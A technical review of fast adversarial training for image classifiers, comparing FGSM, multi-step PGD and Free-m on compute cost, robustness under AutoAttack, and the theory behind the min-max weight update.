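# Fast adversarial training: what cheaper adversarial examples save in compute and cost in robustness

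## The training problem and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered their input. It alternates between an attack, which searches for a small change to the input that makes the network err, and a weight update, which adjusts the network to withstand that change. The search takes most of the computation because it normally runs the whole network several times for each update. Since 2019, researchers have proposed many variants that need less computation, called fast adversarial training, but they disagree about how much robustness is lost.

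### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong because of a small, deliberately chosen change, called the perturbation (δ). To a person, the altered image usually looks unchanged. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this weakness to many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and sums the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range) moves the sum by about 96 times m. Random noise of the same size largely cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the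 same method to work.

The limit ε, called the radius, is the largest perturbation allowed. In most papers it applies to each color value of each pixel separately, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale.

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

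min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. E is the average over the data, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change that the perturbation δ makes to any one input value. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer minimization searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

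In practice the trainer runs an attack, holds the resulting perturbation fixed and takes a descent step on the weights as if the perturbed image were an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem: for a smooth loss, the gradient at an exact inner maximizer gives a descent direction for the min-max problem. Real networks meet neither condition, because their loss has kinks and no practical attack finds the exact maximum. The support is therefore empirical and comes from runs with a fairly thorough attack, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. A large part of the dispute is how far the argument applies to attacks that use less compute.

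### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, and multiplying by ε moves every value as far as the radius allows. If the loss were linear within the radius, this single ascent step would solve the inner maximization exactly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples before adversarial training and 17.9% afterwards. Searching for a harmful direction matters, because training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%.

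Over a radius of 8/255 the loss usually curves, and a direction measured at the original image can be wrong by the time the perturbation reaches the edge. Projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K) therefore measures the direction again after each small move:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε), for t = 0, …, K − 1

The subscript t numbers the steps, α is the step size, and clip moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. The starting point δ₀ is usually random noise within the radius. Mądry and colleagues trained on photographs with seven steps of 2 brightness levels at a radius of 8, and tested with twenty steps. Seven steps of this size could change a value by 14 levels, so clipping is needed to keep the change within the radius.

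### Counting passes

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets of labeled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but a hundred classes, so there are fewer examples of each class. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and it was the first dataset on which adversarial training was too expensive for ordinary laboratories.

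A pass is one forward and backward computation through the whole network on one minibatch, a small group of images processed together. Each ascent step needs a pass to obtain the gradient with respect to the input. The descent step needs another pass, which takes about as much computation, to obtain the gradient with respect to the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore count K + 1 passes per weight update for K-step training. The count is 2 when K = 1, and 1 when there is no attack. Their method, Free-m, also needs only 1 pass per update, because it replays each minibatch m times and takes both gradients from the same backward computation.

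Training on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 takes 391 batches per epoch (the last one is smaller). The computation required for 200 epochs is as follows.

| Training | Passes per weight update | Sweeps through the data | Weight updates | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 200 | 78,200 | 78,200 |
| Single-step | 2 | 200 | 78,200 | 156,400 |
| 7-step | 8 | 200 | 78,200 | 625,600 |
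| Free-8 | 1 | 25 | 78,200 | 78,200 |

Free-8 matches the compute of ordinary training only because Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of passes through the data by m, here 8. The network gets the same number of updates, but it trains on each image in 25 separate passes instead of 200.

The count predicts running time fairly well when everything else stays the same. For one large network on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training, 785 for Free-8 and 5,418 for 7-step training. The 7-step run took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, so the count of 8 slightly overestimates the slowdown. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) puts the slowdown at K instead of K + 1, which is closer to the measured time even though it leaves out the descent step.

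The number of passes does not reliably predict training time across papers. Wong and colleagues list 4,966 minutes for the original 7-step training on CIFAR-10 and 69 minutes for their own version, which still takes seven ascent steps per update. Their version used a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer sweeps through the data, lower numerical precision, and a different network. Comparing minutes from two papers may therefore reveal very little about the attacks in them.

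Some methods also do computation that the number of ascent steps does not capture. GradAlign is a single-step method with a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighboring points aligned, and computing that penalty takes a lot of computation. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods on identical networks and schedules. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds of GPU time, longer than the 28,575 seconds for multi-step PGD training. A single-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) adds part of a pass, a forward computation on the clean images. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 for multi-step training.

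Ranking methods by memory use can reverse the order again. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information gathered earlier in training, finished in 11,200 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, well under half the time of multi-step PGD. But its peak GPU memory was 18.57 GB, compared with 4.47 GB for multi-step PGD, so only multi-step PGD can run on a 16 GB card.

Results tables leave out the runs used for tuning. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) object in *SORA* that several fast methods need extensive tuning for each dataset and network, which defeats their purpose. Four full single-step runs take 625,600 passes, the same as one 7-step run, so trying four settings in full uses up the saving. Pan's method, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, shows the need for tuning. The penalty weight that works on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy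 of only 11.2% on CIFAR-100, against 27.15% after a small search for a better one. Multi-step training also has settings to tune, so a fair comparison should count only the difference in tuning compute between the two.

### Measuring robustness

Every comparison needs at least two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Improving one tends to lower the other. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues found that the ordinarily trained network scored 95.01% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD-20, while the 7-step network scored 87.25% and 45.84%.

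A robust accuracy figure must be reported with the name of the attack, because the result depends on how well the attack searches. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The 17.9% error on MNIST may also understate the true error, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

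More attack steps do not always help, because gradients can stop pointing toward harmful perturbations that still exist. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. Fast training is prone to the same problem. Pan tracked a network through catastrophic overfitting, in which it lost its robustness during single-step training. Its robust accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the network.

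In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) explain how ordinary PGD can fail. A fixed step size that suits one network may not suit another. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also cause failure. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it drives the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

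Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself to the progress of the attack.
- The same self-adjusting PGD on a loss that divides the gaps between output scores by one another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
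- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and so does not suffer from masked ones.

AutoAttack counts a test image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using different attacks helps because one can find failures that another misses. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% scored 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack but 41.16% under the attack with the rescaled loss. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

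The corrections were smaller for adversarial training, but uneven. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for the multi-step network of Mądry and colleagues, from 46.19% to 41.47% for the Free network, and from 46.06% to 43.21% for the single-step network of Wong and colleagues. The three results had been within one point of each other and now spanned more than two and a half, which shows that PGD scores alone can hide a gap of that size. The networks differ in architecture, so the comparison does not settle which training method is best. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy.

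### Four positions on how much ascent to pay for

Weight averaging also affects nearly every recent score. It keeps a running average w̄ of the weights w and uses it as the final model. After each update the trainer sets w̄ to τ·w̄ + (1 − τ)·w. At τ = 0.9995, the value in Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or five sweeps of CIFAR-10. Averaging takes no additional passes. In that benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack score of multi-step training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49% and used about 1% more GPU time. That six-point gain is larger than most changes to the attack can produce, and anyone who compares an averaged single-step model with an unaveraged multi-step one will mistake the effect of averaging for an effect of the attack.

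Researchers hold four broad positions on how much computation to use for ascent. The first group accepts the K + 1 passes of the multi-step attack, arguing that a network can only learn to resist perturbations that the attack finds. The second keeps repeated ascent but reduces the computation, either by sharing one backward computation between the two gradients or by reusing results from earlier attacks. The third holds that one ascent step is enough if the trainer chooses its starting point and size well, or adds a suitable penalty. The fourth would look for further gains outside the attack and put the compute into weight averaging, larger networks or more training data.

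Researchers disagree about whether the shortcuts still solve the min-max problem, because updating the weights before the perturbation is complete may solve a different one. They also disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting, and therefore about whether a fix that adds little computation can be trusted on a new dataset. Much of the dispute over accuracy is about whether the published rankings hold when all methods use the same network, schedule and attack. Nearly all of these results come from small photographs, so it is unclear whether the reductions in compute extend to language models, whose input is text and cannot be shifted by a few brightness levels.

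## The case for a multi-step attack

Researchers who favor multi-step attacks argue that the min-max objective protects a network only if the training attack comes close to solving the inner maximization. If the true worst-case loss at an image is small enough, no perturbation within the radius changes the network's prediction, whatever method an attacker uses. A low training loss gives no such assurance when the training attack falls well short of the worst case, because the network can achieve it by resisting the perturbations that attack produces while others still fool it.

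### How a network beats a weak attack

Mądry and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They trained the same wide network in three ways and measured its accuracy, in percent, under several attacks.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

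The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM-perturbed images more accurately than clean ones, but it misclassified every image perturbed by PGD. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and produces a very narrow range of perturbations, so the network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation, which is called label leaking. At smaller radii the loss is closer to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable training attack. The result also applies only to FGSM started from the clean image, and later single-step methods use a different starting point.

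A network trained with PGD could in principle have the same weakness against a stronger attack. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss leveled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. This was roughly right, since AutoAttack later lowered the multi-step network's robust accuracy by only three points.

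Training against a strong attack also requires a large enough network. Some small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training.

### From the worst perturbation to a weight update

After the attack finds a perturbation, the trainer must update the weights. Write the worst-case loss at one image as φ(θ) = max over δ of g(θ, δ), where g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y). Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it is not obvious that the trainer can hold δ fixed while computing the gradient of φ.

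Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this works. The set of allowed perturbations must be closed and bounded, which holds for any fixed radius. The loss must be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. The slope of the worst-case loss in any direction h is then

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*)

where δ* ranges over all perturbations that attain the maximum at the current weights. If there is only one, the formula reduces to h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*) for every direction h. That makes ∇θ g(θ, δ*) the gradient of φ itself, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss. The worst perturbation does shift as the weights change, but at a maximum no allowed shift raises the loss to first order, so the shift drops out of the calculation.

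Real networks violate the theorem's conditions because their loss has kinks, which come from building blocks such as the ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, while the theorem requires a global maximum. To address this, they restrict the adversary to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point and apply the theorem there. This supports the claim that training makes progress against the perturbation the attack found, but it gives no assurance about the rest of the allowed range.

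A poor solution to the inner maximization can stall training, because the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation can be zero even when the worst-case loss could still fall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) works through a general version of Danskin's theorem that covers functions with kinks, but this version still requires an optimal perturbation. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version for approximate maximizers, but only for continuously differentiable functions. For actual networks, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) relies on good results in practice, as Mądry and colleagues do.

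### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also claimed, as a corollary, that when there are several maximizers, any nonzero gradient at one of them gives a descent direction. Their proof sets h equal to the gradient at the chosen maximizer. The maximum in Danskin's formula is then at least h · h, which is positive, so the worst-case loss rises along h. They conclude that it falls along −h.

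That last step works for a smooth function, but a tie between maximizers can put a kink in φ, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, a co-author of that paper, presents the counterexample with a single weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every perturbation gives the same loss, so the attack may return δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. The update then makes θ negative, so δ = −1 becomes the worst perturbation and the worst-case loss rises.

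In this example θ was already at its best value, but the same thing can happen when θ can still be improved. Suppose a network has two weights and two perturbations tie for worst, with loss gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Stepping against (2, 1) raises the other perturbation's loss at a rate of −(2, 1) · (−1, 1) = 1, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along (0, −1) would lower both losses.

Latorre and colleagues propose searching for such a step with a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It collects several adversarial examples for each image and combines their weight gradients in the best proportions, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes. In the example, one third of (2, 1) plus two thirds of (−1, 1) gives (0, 1), and stepping against it lowers both losses.

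Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near ties appear to be common. The maxima that Mądry and colleagues found had similar losses but lay far apart, at angles close to 90°, and Cevher shows the same pattern. This evidence makes PGD look reliable as an attack, but it weakens the theoretical support for the weight update. If one perturbation's loss is only slightly higher than the others', following its gradient lowers the worst-case loss only until another perturbation's loss becomes the highest, which may happen within a single update.

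Adversarial training may not progress steadily even when the inner maximization is exact. For a linear classifier, one ascent step finds the worst perturbation exactly, but the worst-case loss contains the sum of the weights' absolute values, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that small weights can keep oscillating around zero, so the adversarial loss may rise infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss eventually falls at every step.

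So far the objection has had limited practical effect. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales signals using minibatch statistics). PGD training still did better in networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and they say current theory cannot explain why. DDi also needs several adversarial examples and several weight gradients per image. If the objection matters in practice, it is a reason to use more compute on each update and does not support an attack that uses less.

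Cevher raises a separate problem with maximizing cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two other classes with 0.30 each, and another leaves the same three classes with 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second produces an error. Taking more ascent steps on cross-entropy would not correct this.

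Cevher describes an alternative called BETA, which attacks toward each wrong class separately and trains on the perturbation that brings a wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one. In his comparison of 10-step training on CIFAR-10, BETA avoided the late decline in robust accuracy that occurs with PGD. Implemented directly, BETA requires nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, so it too would increase the compute needed for a good inner maximization.

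### What more steps buy

The gain from the first few steps is large. In the CIFAR-100 runs of Shafahi and colleagues, 2-step training reached 17.08% robust accuracy under PGD-20 in 2,053 minutes, and 7-step training reached 22.76% in 5,157 minutes. The five extra steps added 5.7 points and took 2.5 times as long. The gap persisted under the longer PGD-100 attack and was slightly wider, at 16.50% against 22.52%. Clean accuracy fell from 67.94% with 2 steps to 59.87% with 7.

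Part of the gain may come from how far the attack can move each pixel value. Shafahi and colleagues adapted the code of Mądry and colleagues, who used steps of 2 brightness levels. If Shafahi's group kept that step size for the 2-step run, the attack could move a value only 4 levels from its random start, half the radius. Teymourian and colleagues avoid this limit by using steps of 4 levels in their 2-step baseline and 2 levels in their 10-step one.

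*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tests the number of steps and the step size separately. A small eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 ended up with very similar robustness whether the attack used 10 steps of ε/6, 40, or a number in between. Twelve steps of that size cross the whole allowed range, from −ε to ε, so further steps add little reach. But with the number of steps fixed at 20, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave more robust networks than ε or ε/8.

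*TAET* (2025) found a similar leveling off on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The method trains a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, first on clean images and then against PGD, with a loss designed for the rare classes. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the network from the last epoch, without early stopping.

| Ascent steps | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
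|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.86 | 22.70 | 19.77 |
| 10 | 74.25 | 35.11 | 31.17 |
| 20 | 73.27 | 36.62 | 31.36 |
| 30 | 73.24 | 37.55 | 33.17 |
| 40 | 73.89 | 36.43 | 32.20 |

Going from 5 to 10 steps raised the AutoAttack score by 11.4 points and the time per epoch from 54 to 85 seconds. Going from 10 to 30 steps added 2.0 points and raised the time to 208 seconds. Using 40 steps took 270 seconds per epoch and scored lower than using 30 steps, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise.

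The jump between 5 and 10 steps probably overstates the value of the extra steps. *TAET* gives a step size of 2/255 in its general settings, but its 10-step results are identical to those it lists for 1/255 in a separate comparison of step sizes, so both runs may have used 1/255. The attack starts almost exactly at the clean image, so five steps of that size could not reach the 8/255 radius, while ten could. The 5-step network would then have trained against a smaller radius than the one used to test it, which would also fit its higher clean accuracy.

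These results support using enough steps to cover the full radius and correct the direction along the way, which takes about 7 to 10 steps with sensible step sizes. The results do not show that fewer, larger steps must fail, since only Shafahi and colleagues tested a very short attack, and its step size is uncertain.

### How good the attack must be, and when

The number of steps is only a rough guide to how well an attack has done, because some images need more steps than others. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the result directly, with a quantity they call the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

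c(δ) = ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁ − δ · ∇ₓL

The gradient is taken at the perturbed image, and ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the loss were linear with this gradient, the first term would be the largest increase available from the clean image, the second would be the increase δ already achieves, and the difference would be the increase still available. For example, if two pixels have gradients of 3 and −1 per brightness level, the radius is 8, and the perturbation is (8, 0), the measure is 8 × 4 − 24 = 8. The loss would rise by that amount if the second pixel's perturbation changed from 0 to −8.

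A FOSC of zero means a small further move would not increase the loss, to first order. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues sorted adversarial examples into 20 groups by FOSC, and the groups with lower values had higher loss and lower accuracy. The measure is local, so it cannot detect a perturbation with higher loss elsewhere in the allowed range. It also approaches zero whenever the gradient does, so gradient masking could make a weak attack look well converged.

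Wang and colleagues then tracked FOSC during training. PGD found well-converged perturbations easily at epoch 10 of 120, but less easily later in training. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. Final robustness improved. Perturbations late in training also converged better, and more than 35% had a FOSC below 0.1, up from less than 30%.

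Their full method, dynamic training, lowers the FOSC target steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. The attack on each image stops once it meets the target or has taken ten steps. On a wide network, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 48.70%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' method, but clean accuracy was lower, at 85.03% compared with 87.3%. Under an attack that targets the gap between output scores, the gain in robust accuracy shrank to about half a point, from 46.8% to 47.27%. The evidence that weak early attacks do no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help.

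Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how close training gets to a point where the worst-case loss stops falling. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most s, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss over T updates is at most

A/√T + B·s/μ

A and B are constants that depend on the smoothness of the loss and the noise in the updates, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves downward around its maximum. More training shrinks the first term, but only a better attack shrinks the second. This makes the case for a good inner maximization precise. However, the proof assumes that the loss within the radius forms a single dome, with only one maximizer. That assumption rules out the ties that Latorre and colleagues' objection depends on, and it conflicts with the many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found.

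Work from 2025 saves compute by using ordinary training in the early epochs. *Ignition Phase* does this for the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs. An ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20-step PGD took 123.85, so the total time fell by 8% to 25%. *TAET* uses ordinary training for the first 40 of 100 epochs. Robustness stayed near zero during those epochs, then rose quickly and finished above that of a version trained adversarially throughout. *TAET* reports a 39.2% saving in computation, but the saving is about 34% by its figures, because an ordinary epoch still requires 13.9% of the computation of an adversarial one.

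Savings of this kind cannot exceed the share of epochs that the trainer replaces. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) weakens the attack instead of removing it. Its method, Spiking-PGD, skips part of the network's computation during the attack, and skips less as training proceeds because the threshold for skipping falls. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold decaying at a medium rate, it nearly matched the best clean and robust accuracy of full PGD training with under 30% of the computation. A slower decay kept computation low for longer, but robust accuracy took longer to recover.

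## The case for one shared backward pass

Each backward pass in multi-step training could supply both an input gradient and a weight gradient, but the trainer uses only one. Shafahi and colleagues designed Free-m to use both, so the ascent steps add almost no computation.

### The algorithm

Free-m sets δ to zero once, before training begins. δ holds a separate perturbation for each position in the minibatch, so a batch of 128 images has 128 of them. The trainer draws a minibatch and repeats three operations m times:

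1. Run the network forward on x + δ and backward from the loss. This gives the weight gradient ∇θL, averaged over the minibatch, and the input gradient ∇ₓL of each image.
2. Take a descent step: θ ← θ − η · ∇θL, where η is the learning rate.
3. Take an ascent step: δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε).

The trainer then moves to the next minibatch without resetting δ, so the first image of the new minibatch starts with the perturbation from the first image of the old one.

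Shafahi and colleagues call the repetition minibatch replay. Without it, each image would get one ascent step, and the network would move on to the next minibatch before training on the result. Replay first trains the network on the images with the perturbation left over from the previous minibatch, and then with perturbations that include 1, 2, and up to m − 1 steps computed on the images themselves. The last of the m steps only provides the starting point for the next minibatch. Free-8's eighth update on a minibatch therefore uses perturbations that have had seven steps, as many as in 7-step training.

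Free-m takes much longer steps, though. It moves each value of δ by the whole radius ε per step, while Mądry and colleagues moved it by a quarter of the radius. Because δ starts at zero, each of its values can only be −ε, 0 or ε, and correcting a value from ε to −ε takes two steps.

Free-8 and 7-step training both use eight passes on each minibatch, so they need the same compute per sweep through the data. 7-step training makes one weight update against a finished attack, while Free-8 makes eight updates against an attack still in progress. Free-8 saves compute by dividing the number of sweeps by m (here 8), on the assumption that the number of weight updates determines how long training must last.

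### Why the input gradient is nearly free

The chain rule explains why one backward computation can supply both gradients. Suppose layer l multiplies its input h₍ₗ₋₁₎ by a weight matrix Wₗ to get zₗ, and then applies a simple function such as ReLU to get hₗ. The input to the first layer is h₀ = x + δ. Let eₗ be the gradient of the loss with respect to zₗ. Then

∂L/∂Wₗ = eₗ · h₍ₗ₋₁₎ᵀ and ∂L/∂h₍ₗ₋₁₎ = Wₗᵀ · eₗ

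The first formula gives the weight gradient, and the second carries the computation down to the layer below. Ordinary training already computes e₁ to update the first layer's weights. The input gradient, W₁ᵀ · e₁, takes one more multiplication, which ordinary training skips because there are no weights below the first layer. Since the network receives x + δ, the gradient with respect to δ equals the gradient with respect to x.

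That last multiplication is also one of the smallest in the network. A layer of 3×3 filters that turns 3 color channels into 16 takes 3 × 16 × 9 = 432 multiplications per pixel. A layer with 160 input and 160 output channels, as in the middle of a wide network, takes 230,400. This is consistent with the nearly equal running times of Free-8 and ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

### One update by hand

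A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates the shared computation. Its score is s = w · (x + δ), the label y is +1 or −1, and the logistic loss is L = log(1 + exp(−y · s)). In this example, w = (1, −0.5), x = (0.6, 0.2), y = +1, δ = (0, 0), ε = 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.5.

The score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is −1/(1 + e^0.5) = −0.3775, and both gradients contain this factor:

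- Weight gradient: −0.3775 × (0.6, 0.2) = (−0.2265, −0.0755)
- Input gradient: −0.3775 × (1, −0.5) = (−0.3775, +0.1888)

The descent step changes w to about (1.113, −0.462). The ascent step uses only the signs of the input gradient and sets δ to (−0.1, +0.1).

The trainer computed this δ against the old weights, (1, −0.5), but the network trains on it with the updated weights. Here the mismatch does no harm, because both weights have kept their signs and (−0.1, +0.1) is still the worst perturbation within the radius. In the next replay, the input is (0.5, 0.3) and the loss under the new weights is 0.506, compared with 0.446 for the unperturbed input. The second update moves the weights to about (1.213, −0.403), and clipping leaves δ unchanged.

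Staleness matters when an update changes the sign of a weight. If the second weight had started at −0.02, the descent step would have moved it to about +0.016. The ascent step would still have set the second value of δ to +0.1, which would raise the correct class's score and make the image slightly easier to classify. In a linear model the harm is small, because only weights near zero can change sign in one update and those weights barely affect the score. The harm is not limited in this way in a deep network, because the gradient at one pixel depends on many weights at once.

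### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shafahi and colleagues trained the same wide network with several values of m. Accuracies are percentages, and the number of sweeps is based on a budget of 200.

| Training | Sweeps | Updates using a carried-over perturbation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-2 | 100 | 1 in 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 69.20 | 15.37 |
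| Free-4 | 50 | 1 in 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 65.28 | 20.64 |
| Free-6 | 33 | 1 in 6 | – | – | 64.87 | 23.68 |
| Free-8 | 25 | 1 in 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 62.13 | 25.88 |
| Free-10 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 59.27 | 25.15 |
| 7-step | 200 | none | 87.25 | 45.84 | 59.87 | 22.76 |

On CIFAR-10, Free-8 scored 1.3 points lower than 7-step training on clean images and one point higher under PGD-20, and it took about a seventh of the time. Its lead shrank to 0.1 points under a 100-step attack on the gap between output scores (46.60% against 46.52%). Across five runs of Free-8, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. The 7-step figure comes from a single network that Mądry and colleagues had published, so how much it varies between runs is unknown.

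The CIFAR-100 comparison is stronger because Shafahi and colleagues trained both networks themselves. Free-8 beat 7-step training by 2.3 points on clean images and by 3.1 points under PGD-20, and training took 780 minutes instead of 5,157.

Shafahi and colleagues also checked whether gradient masking could explain the scores. They plotted the loss around two test images and found that it rose fastest in the direction of the attack, as it did for the 7-step network. With an attack radius of 30 levels, the altered images began to resemble the wrong class, which is typical of networks trained with PGD. Two images are weak evidence, and the later AutoAttack scores are a much better test. They confirm that most of the robustness was real, but the Free network scored about two and a half points below the multi-step one, so its small lead on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a stronger attack.

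These tables do not compare the methods at equal compute. They compare Free-8 after 25 sweeps with 7-step training after 200, so they do not show how well 7-step training would have done after 25. If it had done nearly as well, the saving would come from the shorter schedule and not from the shared backward pass. Wong and colleagues later found some support for this explanation when both methods, on a faster schedule, needed about 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy.

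### ImageNet on one workstation

Free-m drew attention mainly because it made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible for a small laboratory. Earlier groups had used 53 or 128 GPUs and trained against targeted attacks, which push an image toward one chosen wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues used four P100 GPUs and trained against untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class and are harder to resist. Each training run of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, took less than 50 hours.

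The radius was 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius on CIFAR-10. Under PGD-100 with steps of one brightness level, Free-8 had 40.0% robust accuracy, the figure in the paper's abstract. Free-4 had higher robust accuracy, at 43.4%, and higher clean accuracy, at 64.4% against 58.1%. A normally trained ResNet-50 scored 76.0% on clean images and 0.04% under the attack. Wong and colleagues reproduced the Free-4 result by rerunning the published code, measuring 43.28% under PGD-50 with ten random starts.

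At a radius of 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared Free-4 with 2-step training, and here multi-step training won clearly.

| Training | Network | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-4 | ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 31.8 | 3,016 |
| 2-step | ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 36.3 | 10,435 |
| Free-4 | ResNet-152 | 64.4 | 36.0 | about 7,200 |

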